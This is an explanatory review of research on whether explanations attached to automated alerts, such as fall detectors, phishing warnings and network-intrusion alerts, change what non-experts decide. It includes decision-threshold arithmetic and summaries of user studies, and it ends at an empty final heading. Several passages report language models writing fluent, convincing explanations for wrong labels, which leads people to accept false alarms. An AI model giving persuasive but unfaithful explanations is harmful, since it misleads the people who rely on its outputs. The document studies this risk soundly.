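# Do explanations of automated alerts and recommendations change what non-experts do, and what happens when they are misread?

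## What is being explained, to whom, and when has a decision changed?

Automated systems warn people that a relative may have fallen, an email may be fraudulent or a borrower may not repay, and many of these systems also give a reason. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence call such a reason an explanation, meaning information shown with a system's output to tell a person why the system produced it. Much of their work has served engineers who want to debug their own models. Non-expert users are a larger group. They have no training in machine learning and usually no professional training in the subject of the output, but they act on it or live with its effects. Designers hope that explanations will help these people make better decisions. Experiments have tested that hope with very different measures, from whether people like an explanation to whether they make fewer mistakes.

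### One alert and five ways to explain it

In an invented case, a woman's phone displays the message "Your mother may have fallen" at 02:14. Sensors in her mother's flat have detected a sudden drop from standing height to the floor in the hallway, then four minutes without movement. A model (a program that has learned from recordings of falls and ordinary movement) gave these readings a score of 0.85, and the system sends an alert whenever the score passes 0.70. The daughter, who lives forty minutes away, can phone, wake a neighbour, drive over or go back to sleep.

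She has grounds for doubt, because many fall alerts are false alarms. *Using Low-Resolution Non-Invasive Infrared Sensors to Classify Activities and Falls* (2022) reports 12 fall alerts from older adults' homes during 2019. A call centre confirmed one fall, a small one that needed no help, and the other 11 alerts came from events such as cleaning or moving a cooker. *SiFall* (2023) describes a three-day trial with one test subject. Sitting down on a sofa caused most of the nine false alarms on the first day, and an object falling from a wardrobe caused another on the second day.

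What could the phone show her besides the alert? Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, collected twelve forms of explanation that need no technical knowledge and tried them as cards with 32 laypeople. Some of the main forms, plus a heat map and a written sentence, would look like this for the fall alert:

| Form | What the daughter would see |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Sudden drop: +0.45. Four minutes without movement: +0.25. Time of night: +0.05. |
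| Counterfactual explanation | "With any movement in the first minute, the score would have stayed below 0.70 and you would have received no alert." |
| Similar examples | The three stored recordings closest to this one: two real falls, and an evening when someone dropped onto a low sofa. |
| Heat map | A grid with a row for each sensor and a column for each minute, darkest at the hallway sensor from the drop onwards. |
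| Written rationale | "Possible fall, mainly because of a sudden drop in the hallway with no movement afterwards." |

Feature importance measures how much each input contributed to a model's output. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2023) describes how a common method, SHAP, calculates this. SHAP borrows from game theory, treating the inputs as players who must divide the output fairly. For each input, it compares the model's output with and without that input, over every combination of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average of the differences. The contributions and a baseline add up to the model's output, here 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.85. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simple linear model to the outputs they produce.

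A counterfactual explanation is found by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that would produce a different output. It does not assign weights to the inputs, and a list of weights does not show how far any one reading would have to change for the alert to disappear.

Engineers already produce such explanations for real detectors. In *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026) computed SHAP scores for each frame of a moving skeleton and smoothed them over time; the results highlighted unstable legs and changes in trunk posture. Gillani and colleagues combined feature importance, simple decision trees and counterfactual analysis for a radar detector, as summarised in *Toward Postural State Classification in Immersive VR with Multimodal Data* (2026). *GNN-XAR* (2025) describes software that turns the most important sensor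 events in a home into a one-sentence explanation, for instance that Bob "was near the fridge, then he opened the fridge multiple times".

Each conversion loses information. The sentence in the table leaves out the numbers, so a daughter who reads it cannot tell that the drop counted almost twice as much as the stillness.

Every row of the table is a local explanation, which explains one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for example that this detector depends mostly on sudden drops and hardly at all on the time of night. The daughter could read that on the day she installs the sensors, but she could not learn from it what set off the alert at 02:14.

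### The reason for the output and the cause of the event

If the mother did fall, the cause may have been a loose rug or a new blood pressure pill, but neither appears in any of the five explanations. They list the readings that led to the model's output, such as four minutes without movement, which is associated with falls but doesn't cause them.

The word "because" blurs this difference. In *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems*, Das, Nishimura and colleagues (2021) generated sentences such as one stating that the activity is cooking because the thermostat near the kitchen read high temperatures. The warmth is evidence of the cooking and very likely a result of it. Hashemi and colleagues point out that SHAP has the same limit, since it does not take causal relations into account.

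A faithful explanation correctly reports what drove the output, even if the output is wrong. For example, an explanation of a false fall alarm is faithful if it reports the sudden drop that triggered the alarm, even though what dropped was a basket of laundry. An explanation can also be sensible, meaning that it sounds right, without being faithful. Das and colleagues found that SHAP gave "accurate" explanations in 92% of cases, but their test measured whether explanations were sensible. They counted an explanation as accurate if it mentioned at least one sensor from a hand-made list of those near where the activity happens. An explanation of bathing that mentions a bathroom sensor passes that test whatever the model used. A misreading is a conclusion that the explanation does not support, such as taking a faithful explanation as proof of a fall or a sensible one as proof of faithfulness.

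### Three kinds of non-expert

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that anyone who calls a system interpretable must say to whom. They distinguished operators, who receive the output, from executors, who make the decision, and decision-subjects, whom the decision affects. A non-expert is often both operator and executor, so it is more useful to distinguish people who act on an alert, people who decide about somebody else, and people about whom others decide.

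The daughter and the recipient of a phishing warning both belong to the first group. They need to know whether the event is really happening, and they can often check by phoning the mother or the supposed sender, though the daughter has little time.

A clerk who processes loan or housing applications makes decisions about other people. The clerk usually has longer to think, but mistakes mostly harm the applicant. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes such decision makers as buffers between a system's recommendations and more vulnerable people, and adds that some have little incentive to take the applicant's side.

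The applicant cannot override a refusal, but an explanation can help them contest it or find recourse, meaning something they can do to turn the refusal into an approval. "Low income: −0.30" may let the clerk spot a typing error, but it does not tell the applicant what income would be enough. The lender may prefer not to disclose that because, as Tomsett and colleagues note, an applicant who understands the system well may be able to game it.

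One person can hold several roles at once, like a driver who consults a route planner and then sits in the traffic. The evidence that a decision has changed depends on the role. The daughter decides whether to get up, and the clerk decides whether to approve the application. The applicant makes no decision about the output, but may later appeal or repay a debt, which may then change the lender's answer.

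### From output to outcome

Tomsett and colleagues also distinguished the explanation a system provides from the interpretation a person forms. Several more steps lie between an output and anything that matters to the mother, and researchers tend to measure one or two.

| Step | In the fall case | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The score passes 0.70 | The detector's own accuracy |
| Explanation | The phone displays a reason | Preference: do people want it or like it? |
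| Reading | The daughter takes in the content | Comprehension: can she restate it, or predict what the system will do? |
| Inference | She forms a view on whether her mother is on the floor | Ratings of trust or confidence |
| Action | She phones, drives or goes back to sleep | Reliance (did she follow the output?) and accuracy (was her decision right?) |
| Outcome | Her mother gets help in time, or does not | Result: time on the floor, injury, money lost |

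Preferences are the easiest data to collect. Das and colleagues asked 144 people, recruited online, to imagine looking after Pat, an elderly patient with dementia, from a distance. Participants preferred a sentence with reasons to a bare label for 84.3% of activities. They took no action on Pat's behalf, so the figure cannot show what they would have done. Despite their preference for reasons, participants agreed less often that the home had identified Pat's activity correctly when they saw explanations from LIME than when they saw only the label, although every label was correct.

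Comprehension tests and trust ratings can both mislead about which explanations help people decide correctly. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed adults in the United States 24 plates of food, along with a simulated AI that judged fat content and was wrong a quarter of the time. The AI explained its answers with either pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. One group of 183 people predicted the AI's answers, a common test of comprehension. They scored 64% with both kinds of explanation, and most preferred the similar plates. Another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with explanations. Most of these 65 preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% with ingredient lists.

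The prediction test had shown no difference between the two kinds of explanation, but in the real task people preferred the one that left them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it. The groups were small, but repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

A correct decision may still not help. Min and Min (2026), in *AI in Long-Term Care*, follow a fall alert in a professional care setting from the sensor to the nurse who checks it, and then to the response. Even if the alert is right and the nurse reads it correctly, the resident may still wait on the floor because nobody is clearly responsible for the next step or too few staff are on duty. Their article is a viewpoint based on professional experience and a selective reading of the literature, so it shows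 where the process can fail but not how often it does. The same problem arises at home if the daughter correctly judges that her mother has fallen but the only neighbour with a key is away.

### What counts as good reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behavior, and one can occur without the other. A daughter who has little trust in the sensors may still drive over because her mother doesn't answer the phone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance, 20 of them with novices. Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Reliance is appropriate when a person can tell right outputs from wrong ones and acts accordingly.

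The twelve alerts of 2019 show why simpler counts mislead. A relative who rushed over every time would have agreed with the system in all twelve cases but overrelied on it in eleven. One who ignored every alert would have been right in eleven of the twelve cases (92% accuracy), but the one real fall would have been a missed event, meaning a real event on which nobody acts.

Researchers disagree about how to measure reliance on advice. Ten of the 22 studies compare the person's final decision with the correct answer and the system's advice. This method counts people who follow wrong advice as overreliant, even if they would have made the same mistake alone. Another ten use an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which participants answer first, then see the advice and may revise. This approach counts only cases where the first answer differs from the advice. Among cases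 where the first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, a measure called relative AI reliance gives the share in which the person switched. A companion measure, relative self-reliance, covers cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

This method works better for a participant classifying hotel reviews than for a daughter woken by a fall alert, because she had no opinion before the phone rang. One could treat her silence as a first answer of "no fall", then check whether she changes that answer when the alert is real and keeps it when the alert is false.

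The definition of overreliance varies even within Raees and Papangelis's review. The main text counts any acceptance of wrong advice, while the formula in the appendix counts only cases where people changed a correct first answer to a wrong one. Two studies can therefore report different numbers for overreliance and both be correct. Thirteen studies measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance. That balance is poorly suited to fall alerts, because dismissing a real alert is likely to do more harm than making an unnecessary drive.

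### The same output, with and without the explanation

If the daughter gets up after an alert with a reason, the reason may have had nothing to do with it. The bare alert might have been enough. To find the effect of the explanation, researchers have to hold the output fixed and vary only what comes with it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the behavioural value of an explanation accordingly:

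value of the explanation = average result with the output and the explanation − average result with the same output alone

Researchers must assign people to versions at random, because those who choose to open an explanation probably differ from those who don't. The "result" can be accuracy or any other score, including one that penalises a missed fall more heavily than a trip made for a false alarm.

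The measured effect of explanations depends heavily on the comparison group. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people answered 46% of questions correctly without AI, 68% with recommendations alone, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with the full system than without AI, but the explanations account for six of those points.

Explanations can also make decisions worse. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether beer reviews were positive. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that one type of explanation lowered accuracy by about two points compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. A meta-analysis cited by Guo and colleagues found no significant gain in decision quality from explanations.

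Even a clean comparison does not show why an explanation helped. Guo and colleagues also reexamined an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Heat maps of the words that influenced the model's predictions raised accuracy by about ten points, while heat maps of random words raised it by about seven, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit may have come from having highlights at all, perhaps because they made people read more closely.

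Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who already has all the model's inputs gains nothing from an explanation, because software computes the explanation from those inputs and the output. On that account, explanations help people who have the facts but do not make full use of them. The daughter receiving the alert does not have the facts, so a line about four minutes without movement gives her new information. It might help her just as much if it were presented as a plain reading, with no claim about why the system sent the alert. To separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the new information, an experiment would need a third group that receives the alert and the raw readings.

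## How can a reason justify ignoring an alert?

A reason justifies ignoring an alert when it makes the event so improbable that the burden of checking outweighs the expected benefit. Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. Their rule for this decision dates from 1975 and applies to fall alerts almost unchanged.

### When a check is worth its cost

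The daughter should act when

probability that the event is real, given the alert and the explanation × loss that acting averts > cost of acting

Suppose that missing a fall is 50 times as bad for her as the trouble of one check, and that checking prevents all of that harm. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a real fall exceeds 1/50, or 2%. She should get up even for alerts that are very probably false, because preventing the harm from one real fall justifies the trouble of up to 49 false alarms.

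*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies this reasoning to the body's defences, such as pain and vomiting. When responding does little harm but missing a danger does serious harm, even the best possible system will produce many false alarms. More information can make them less frequent without reducing safety, and an explanation might give that information to the person who receives the alert.

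*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents Pauker and Kassirer's medical rule, under which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. For the daughter, checking a real fall means a loss of 1 instead of 50, so B is 49. Checking a false alarm means a loss of 1 and no gain, so H is 1. The threshold is again 1/50.

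Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the threshold depends on how well the treatment works and on how the patient weighs its harms. In the daughter's case, if half the damage is done before she finishes her forty-minute drive, acting averts only 25 units and the threshold rises to 4%. If she would have to wake and bring a baby, the burden of the trip might be 5 units, which puts the threshold at 10%. The same reason can therefore justify going back to sleep for one person but not for another.

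### How a reason shifts the probability

Before a user reads any reason, the probability that an alert is real depends partly on the base rate, or how common the event is. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) describes an alarm for faulty products that was right nine times out of ten, in a task where half of all products were faulty. If only one product in 100 were faulty, about one in twelve of the same alarm's alerts would be right. It would still catch 90% of the faulty products, but would also flag 10% of the much larger number of good ones.

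If 100 of 1,000 fall alerts are real, each alert has a 10% chance of being real. That is well above the 2% threshold, so without any reasons the daughter does best to check all 1,000. Ignoring them all would be as bad as making 5,000 checks.

Some of the alerts come with the reason "only one sensor fired". It accompanies 5 of the 100 real alerts (5%) and 540 of the 900 false ones (60%). The ratio of these two shares, 1/12, is the likelihood ratio of the cue. Multiplying the earlier odds by it gives the new odds: 1 to 9 becomes 1 to 108, a probability of 0.9%. That is below the threshold, so she should ignore these alerts. But suppose the same reason in fact accompanies 30 real alerts:

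| | With 5 real alerts | With 30 real alerts |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts with this reason | 540 | 540 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Probability that the event is real | 5/545 = 0.9% | 30/570 = 5.3% |
| Saved by ignoring these alerts | 545 | 570 |
| Lost through missed events | 250 | 1,500 |
| Net result | +295 | −930 |

In both columns the reason is evidence against a fall, and at least 94% of the alerts that carry it are false. Yet ignoring those alerts is right in one column and a serious mistake in the other. Ignoring them stops being the better choice once there are 12 or more real alerts. The daughter cannot tell from the sentence which column applies to her, and she could not work it out from a few months of alerts.

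Guo and colleagues (2025) measure the value of information as the best expected result with it minus the best expected result without it. By that measure, the reason is worth 295 in the first column and nothing in the second, where an ideal reasoner would read it and check anyway. Someone who finds the reason convincing bears the loss of 930. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that in models of this kind, reliance depends on the stakes and on how correct people believe the system and themselves to be. A reason can change those beliefs without changing how correct the system or the person actually is.

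A reason can also be informative without changing what someone does. Of the 455 alerts without the "one sensor" reason, 95 (21%) are real. A message that several sensors fired would roughly double the daughter's estimate from 10%, but she would have checked at 10% anyway. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to change what the doctor does. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) similarly concludes that when a review is burdensome, the best advice focuses on the beliefs at which a person would start or stop reviewing and omits finer distinctions.

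By the same rule, a reason can also justify responding to an alert. If only 10 of the 1,000 alerts were real, the daughter should ignore an alert that came without a reason, but a reason that tripled the odds would raise the probability of a real alert to 2.9% and justify getting up.

Often the daughter can do something between driving over and going back to sleep. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 version of the medical rule with two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a test in between. The daughter's equivalent of a test is a phone call. Suppose the drive is the check with a burden of 1, a call has a burden of 0.1, and her mother always answers unless she has fallen. Calling first, and driving only if nobody answers, is then better than ignoring the alert whenever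 the probability of a fall is above about 0.2%. The "one sensor" alerts, at 0.9%, are worth a call, and so are all the others, so the reason no longer affects what she should do. The reason regains some value if her mother tends to sleep through the phone.

### A sound decision can still miss a fall

A daughter who correctly follows the reason in the first column will ignore five real falls. Under the usual definition, all five count as underreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging decisions by how they turned out. They imagine an ideal decision maker who, whenever the person and the system disagree, sides with whichever has the higher expected payoff given the available information. They define the appropriate level of reliance as how often this decision maker sides with the system.

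This agrees with the rule for alerts. If the daughter's own answer before any check is "no fall", she disagrees with every alert, and she should follow the alert whenever checking has a better expected result than ignoring it. She would then check 455 of the 1,000 alerts and ignore 545, at a total cost of 705.

The framework also separates two sources of loss. People may follow a system too often or too seldom, or they may follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. A daughter who checked 455 alerts at random would show exactly the appropriate level of reliance, but she would miss about 55 of the 100 falls, and her total cost would be about 3,180. An explanation that only makes her trust alerts more or less in general does not reduce the second loss.

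### What the gain depends on

Even a reason that separates real from false alerts as sharply as in the first column can mislead the daughter if it isn't faithful. Suppose the software sometimes writes "only one sensor fired" when three did. If someone had counted how often each sentence came with a real fall, the count would already reflect such errors, and the sentence might still be useful. The daughter has no such count, so she relies on what the sentence means. A falling person usually sets off several sensors, so a single one suggests a glitch. She has no basis for that inference if the statement is untrue. Even a true statement doesn't guarantee a gain, because the sentence could be faithful in both columns of the table.

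She also has to read it correctly, with little room for error. She might take another message, such as "hallway sensor fired first", to mean that only one sensor fired. If this mistake leads her to wrongly dismiss 7% of the other 455 alerts, the extra missed falls cancel the gain of 295.

People misread some explanations because of what they leave out. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models software that shows a person a few facts out of many. A naive reader takes the facts at face value, while a sophisticated one also asks why the software chose them. In one of the paper's examples, adapted here to the flat, three situations are equally likely: only the hallway sensor fired, only the bathroom sensor fired, or neither did. The software can show only one reading, and it shows a sensor that fired if there is one. When neither fired, the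 daughter sees "hallway sensor: quiet". If she is naive, she raises her estimate of the chance that the bathroom sensor fired from a third to a half. A sophisticated reader would realise that the software would have shown the bathroom sensor had it fired, and conclude that both were quiet. The statement is true, but the naive reader's overall estimate would have been closer to the truth without it.

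Guo and Spiess found a similar effect in a simulation with survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated naive reader judged a home, including its price, more accurately from ten selected features than from all 43. However, the software had the true price when it selected those features, whereas a fall detector has no confirmation that anyone has fallen.

Finally, reading explanations takes time. A gain of 295 checks over 1,000 alerts is about 0.3 of a check per alert. If a check takes ten minutes, spending three minutes on each explanation would cancel that gain. It would also delay help for anyone who is really on the floor.

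### What the daughter knows and the sensors do not

Besides giving information about the fall, a reason can show the daughter which of the things she already knows matter. Suppose her mother wears a wristband that can trigger the same alert as the sensors in the flat. An alert arrives at eleven in the morning, when the daughter knows her mother is at the doctor's, but the system has no record of the appointment. Without a reason, the daughter can't tell whether to ignore the alert, since her mother could have fallen in the waiting room. If the reason is "sudden drop at the hallway sensor", she can ignore the alert, because her mother is not in the hallway. If the reason is "sudden drop at the wristband", her mother may have fallen while out, and the daughter knows to phone the doctor's office.

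The hallway reason could do this even if it came with the same share of real and false alerts, so that its likelihood ratio was 1. A call-centre worker who didn't know about the appointment would learn nothing from it about whether anyone had fallen. Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that an explanation with little direct information about the event can be more useful than an informative one if it helps people make better use of their private knowledge. But someone with no relevant knowledge can benefit only if the explanation itself contains information about the event, such as the probability that the system is right.

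People do not always use private knowledge when it would help. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products using an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average the algorithm's figure with their own, giving it the same weight each time, whether or not they knew something valuable that the algorithm lacked. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Similarly, the daughter might take every alert half seriously, including those that arrive while her mother is out. In a second experiment, telling participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced error by 25%. This supports the idea that people need to know what a system has taken into account before they can correct it, though predicting demand allows more thought than responding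 to a fall alert.

Private knowledge that overlaps with an explanation can lead a person to count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats the benefit of an AI's advice as the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus the loss from using it badly, for example by double counting. A weaker version of the "one sensor" cue, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, would lower the probability of a fall from 10% to 2.7%, so the daughter should still check. But if she has already seen in the app that only the hallway sensor responded, and then treats the written reason as fresh evidence, she applies the ratio twice, arrives at 0.7%, and goes back to sleep. In the paper's model, double counting can make informative advice harmful, which could never happen to an ideal reasoner.

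People can also dismiss an alert because a plausible reason makes them think of something true that doesn't explain what triggered it. Suppose the explanation for the 02:14 alert reads "movement at an unusual time of night". The daughter remembers that her mother often goes to the bathroom around two, and she relaxes. That habit does explain the hour, but the hour barely affected the score, which came mostly from the sudden drop and the four minutes without movement. The habit explains neither of these. If the explanation had mentioned them, she would have tried to think of something else that could explain them, and might have found nothing.

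## What do people do when an alert comes with an explanation?

Researchers have asked people about explained alerts far more often than they have observed how people respond. In home care, almost all the evidence is opinion. Security researchers have recorded some decisions, mostly in simulations, and browser makers have logged millions of real responses to warnings. Few of these studies compare true alerts with false ones, even though persuading more people to act helps only when the alert is true.

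### Watching over someone from a distance

In the study closest to the daughter's situation, Das and colleagues asked participants to imagine looking after Pat. They trained a model on 92 days of sensor data from one home and used four methods to write sentences explaining its output. Each participant compared these sentences with the activity label alone for up to eight activities. In a 2023 revision of the paper, they report nearly the same preference for explanations as in 2021 (83%). They also cover both synchronous and asynchronous monitoring, which roughly mean following events as they happen and catching up later.

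The sentences also changed what people believed about the system. In the 2021 results, participants were more confident that the home could track Pat's activities when they saw sentences from SHAP or Anchors than when they saw only the label. Anchors is a method that looks for a short rule sufficient to produce the output. But SHAP sentences did not make participants more confident than the label alone did that the home had identified the current activity correctly. LIME sentences raised doubts about correct labels, which Das and colleagues blame on confusing wording. One LIME sentence attributed cooking partly to moderate temperatures near the bathroom, which looks irrelevant. The same doubt about a fall alert could lead someone to ignore a real fall.

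The study cannot show how people treat false alerts, because every label that participants saw was correct. When the model named an activity, it was right 73% of the time, averaged over ten activities. Das and colleagues also removed explanations that failed their test of whether a sentence was sensible. By their count, about 8% of SHAP sentences and 36% of LIME sentences would fail it. A real carer would therefore have to decide what to do when a wrong label came with a sensible explanation, or a correct label with an odd one.

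The speed of generating an explanation also matters. On a desktop computer, SHAP took 695 seconds to explain one activity, while LIME took about six. A delay of almost twelve minutes hardly matters in a daily activity log, but a fall alert would have to go out without its explanation or delay help for the person who fell.

Language models can write more fluent sentences than the templates of 2021. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025), Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues built two systems. In one, a language model names the activity and explains its answer in the same reply. In the other, a separate model supplies the label and the most important sensor events, and the language model only writes the explanation. In two surveys with more than 200 people in total, participants preferred these explanations to rule-based ones, but the surveys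 did not measure decisions. Fiori and colleagues consider overreliance the main risk, because the language models also wrote intuitive explanations for wrong labels.

A system that only writes explanations can hardly avoid this, because it receives a label and a list of events and has to connect them whether or not the label is right. The odd sentence about bathroom temperatures raised doubts about a correct label. Fluent wording might have prevented those doubts, but when a label is wrong, it could equally hide the oddness that should raise them.

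The instructions for the system that does both jobs also tell the language model to leave out technical details such as the type of sensor. This makes the text easier to read, but a daughter who knows her mother is at the doctor's needs to know whether the hallway sensor or the wristband triggered the alert.

The daughter could also ask what happened. *Designing a human-centered intelligent system to monitor & explain abnormal patterns* (2023) describes a system that explains unusual activity in a dialogue with the carer and lets the older adult report how they are. If her mother were able to send a message, the daughter would learn more from it than from any account of sensor readings.

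*Remindful* (Lai and Mihailidis, 2026) provides some evidence about what carers do in real homes. The researchers installed tablets in the homes of two people with dementia. The tablets displayed reminders about everyday tasks, and the person could answer each reminder with "Done", "Do Later" or "Not Done". The carer received daily reports of missed reminders. In a family home where a granddaughter was the carer, the system logged responses to 120 of 144 reminders over four weeks. In a couple's apartment, it logged responses to only 252 of 979 over eight weeks.

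One man's log showed that he had missed three quarters of his reminders, which was weak evidence that he had skipped the tasks, though it could suggest decline. The log correctly recorded that nobody had answered the tablet in time. His spouse said that he sometimes completed tasks after the time for answering had run out, and that appointments and transport delays kept him away from home. Touchscreens caused trouble in both households, and technical failures added to the gaps.

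His spouse said the system did change what she did. She called it "a reminder for me, not for him", because hearing a prompt led her to check whether he had done the task. Lai and Mihailidis studied only two households, with no comparison group, and missed tasks are less urgent than falls. Still, the spouse could correct a misleading log because she lived with the person it described, which would be much harder for a relative who saw only the count.

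### Warnings about emails and smart-home settings

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get people to reveal passwords or other personal data. In *APOLLO*, Desolda, Greco and Viganò (2024) used an OpenAI language model to write warnings that explain why an email looks dangerous. In January 2024, they showed screenshots of four emails to 20 people recruited online and asked them to imagine clicking the link in each. Participants then saw a warning with a short reason, for example that the link led to a very new web address and that scammers often use new ones.

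Three of the emails were phishing and one was a genuine message from Facebook. The tool correctly classified the genuine email as legitimate, so the researchers made it generate a warning about a real but harmless feature of that email. The warning was not a faithful explanation, because the tool had not classified the email as phishing.

On average, participants rated each of the four warnings at least 4.75 out of 5 for being understandable and at least 3.8 for trust, and Desolda and colleagues found no significant differences among them. People therefore seem to have trusted the false alarm, a warning about a genuine email, about as much as the others, although a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate difference. A clear explanation made the false alarm as easy to understand as a true one, but apparently did not help people recognise that it was false.

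*APOLLO* also reports that, when asked which action the warning was recommending, 76.2% of people chose the safest action after three of the warnings and 61.9% after the fourth. (These percentages match 16 and 13 out of 21 answers, although the study had 20 participants.) The percentages measure whether people understood the advice, and a person can know that a warning advises against opening a website and open it anyway. For the genuine email, following the warning would have been a mistake.

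The explained warnings did better on this question than the standard Chrome, Firefox and Edge warnings, which give no specific reason. But the browser figures came from an earlier study with different participants, and the browser warnings also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the explanation.

Such a tool could raise many false alarms. The language model classified 97% of emails correctly without outside information about their links. When the researchers added false information, its accuracy fell below 50%, mainly because it flagged genuine emails as phishing. A tool making these mistakes would also give a fluent explanation for each one.

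In a small pilot study, people revised decisions after reading explanations. Cena, Gena and colleagues (2023), in *From psychological traits to safety warnings*, asked 16 people to review rules for a smart home, such as one that turns off the garden watering when the air is humid. Participants said whether they would apply each rule. The researcher then showed them any safety warning for it and asked whether they would keep their choice. A random half saw only the type of risk, for example "cybersecurity", while the other half read a detailed explanation.

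In a study by Cena and colleagues, people who read detailed explanations changed their minds more often than those who saw only labels, especially when the risk was not obvious. Those who saw only labels very rarely did. Cena and colleagues do not say how many choices changed, so the size of this effect is unknown. Five of the eight people who read detailed explanations said the warnings influenced their decision, compared with three of the eight who saw labels.

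This is evidence about behaviour, although the choices were simulated and nobody had to use the rules. It does not show that the new choices were better, because the automated service that identified the risks may have flagged harmless rules. If it did, a more persuasive explanation would have led people to reject something useful. The detailed text also contained facts about the danger that the label left out, and those facts alone may have changed people's minds.

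### True and false alerts in network security

Smart-home owners may also receive alerts about attacks on their network, in terms such as "MALWARE-CNC Harakit botnet traffic". In *ChatIDS*, Jüttner, Grimmer and Buchmann (2023) proposed using a language model to translate such alerts for people without security training. Their first requirement is that users can assess how likely an alert is to be false.

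Jüttner and colleagues' instructions to the language model work against this requirement. They told the model that the system had detected an intrusion, and asked it to describe the intrusion, explain the consequences of doing nothing, list steps to take and motivate the user to act. They did not ask for the chance of an error, or for signs by which a user could recognise one. They evaluated the texts for 20 alerts without testing how users respond, and note that the effect on security is hard to measure because it depends on the user.

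Two experiments compared correct outputs with wrong ones, but their participants had technical training and so offer a contrast with non-experts. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation*, studied alerts about changes to shared software. Developers often build on other people's code, and the maintainers of that code sometimes fix a security flaw without announcing it. A detector looks for such fixes and alerts developers that they should update.

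Ten software security students, all with one to three years of experience as developers and testers, examined six changes that the detector had flagged. Four of the alerts were true and two were false. Five students saw only the alert. The other five also read a sentence describing the supposed flaw, its cause and what an attacker could do with it. Adding up the results for each kind of alert gives:

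| | Alert with explanation | Alert only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on true alerts | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Average time on true alerts | 106 seconds | 127 seconds |
| Correct answers on false alerts | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time on false alerts | 148 seconds | 139 seconds |

Sun and colleagues conclude that explanations helped participants with true alerts but slowed them down on false ones without improving their accuracy. Screen recordings showed participants stopping to consider whether the irrelevant explanations were right. The pattern is plausible, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. With five people in each group, one careful or careless participant could account for most of the differences.

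The explanations were little help against false alarms, perhaps because the separate model that wrote them was trained on descriptions of real flaws, so it described a flaw even when there was none. It gave "improper validation of user-supplied input" as the cause for three of the four true alerts and one of the two false ones. A reason that fits true and false alerts about equally well barely changes the probability that an alert is true, however specific it sounds.

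Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, had 57 people with some experience of AI or machine learning make decisions about possible attacks on drones. Each examined 20 verdicts from a detection system, 14 right and six wrong. One group saw only the verdicts. Another could use a dashboard with feature importance, counterfactual explanations and other tools, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same information. Participants made a decision before and after using the tools.

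| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Final decision was correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the system's correct answer after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both tools raised accuracy, but mostly by making people agree with a system that was usually right. Someone who accepted all 20 verdicts without reading anything would have been correct 70% of the time. The chatbot group did about as well, and the dashboard group did slightly better. But when the system was wrong, people became much more likely to abandon a correct judgement.

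The same increase in agreement would be harmful with a less accurate system. Eleven of the twelve fall alerts from 2019 were false, so an explanation that simply made people accept more alerts would mostly add unnecessary trips. The extra trips could still be worthwhile if each is a small burden compared with a missed fall. Nguyen and colleagues do not weigh errors in this way. They also combine all six wrong verdicts, so their results cannot show whether explanations affected false alarms and missed attacks differently.

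### Browser warnings that people obey without understanding

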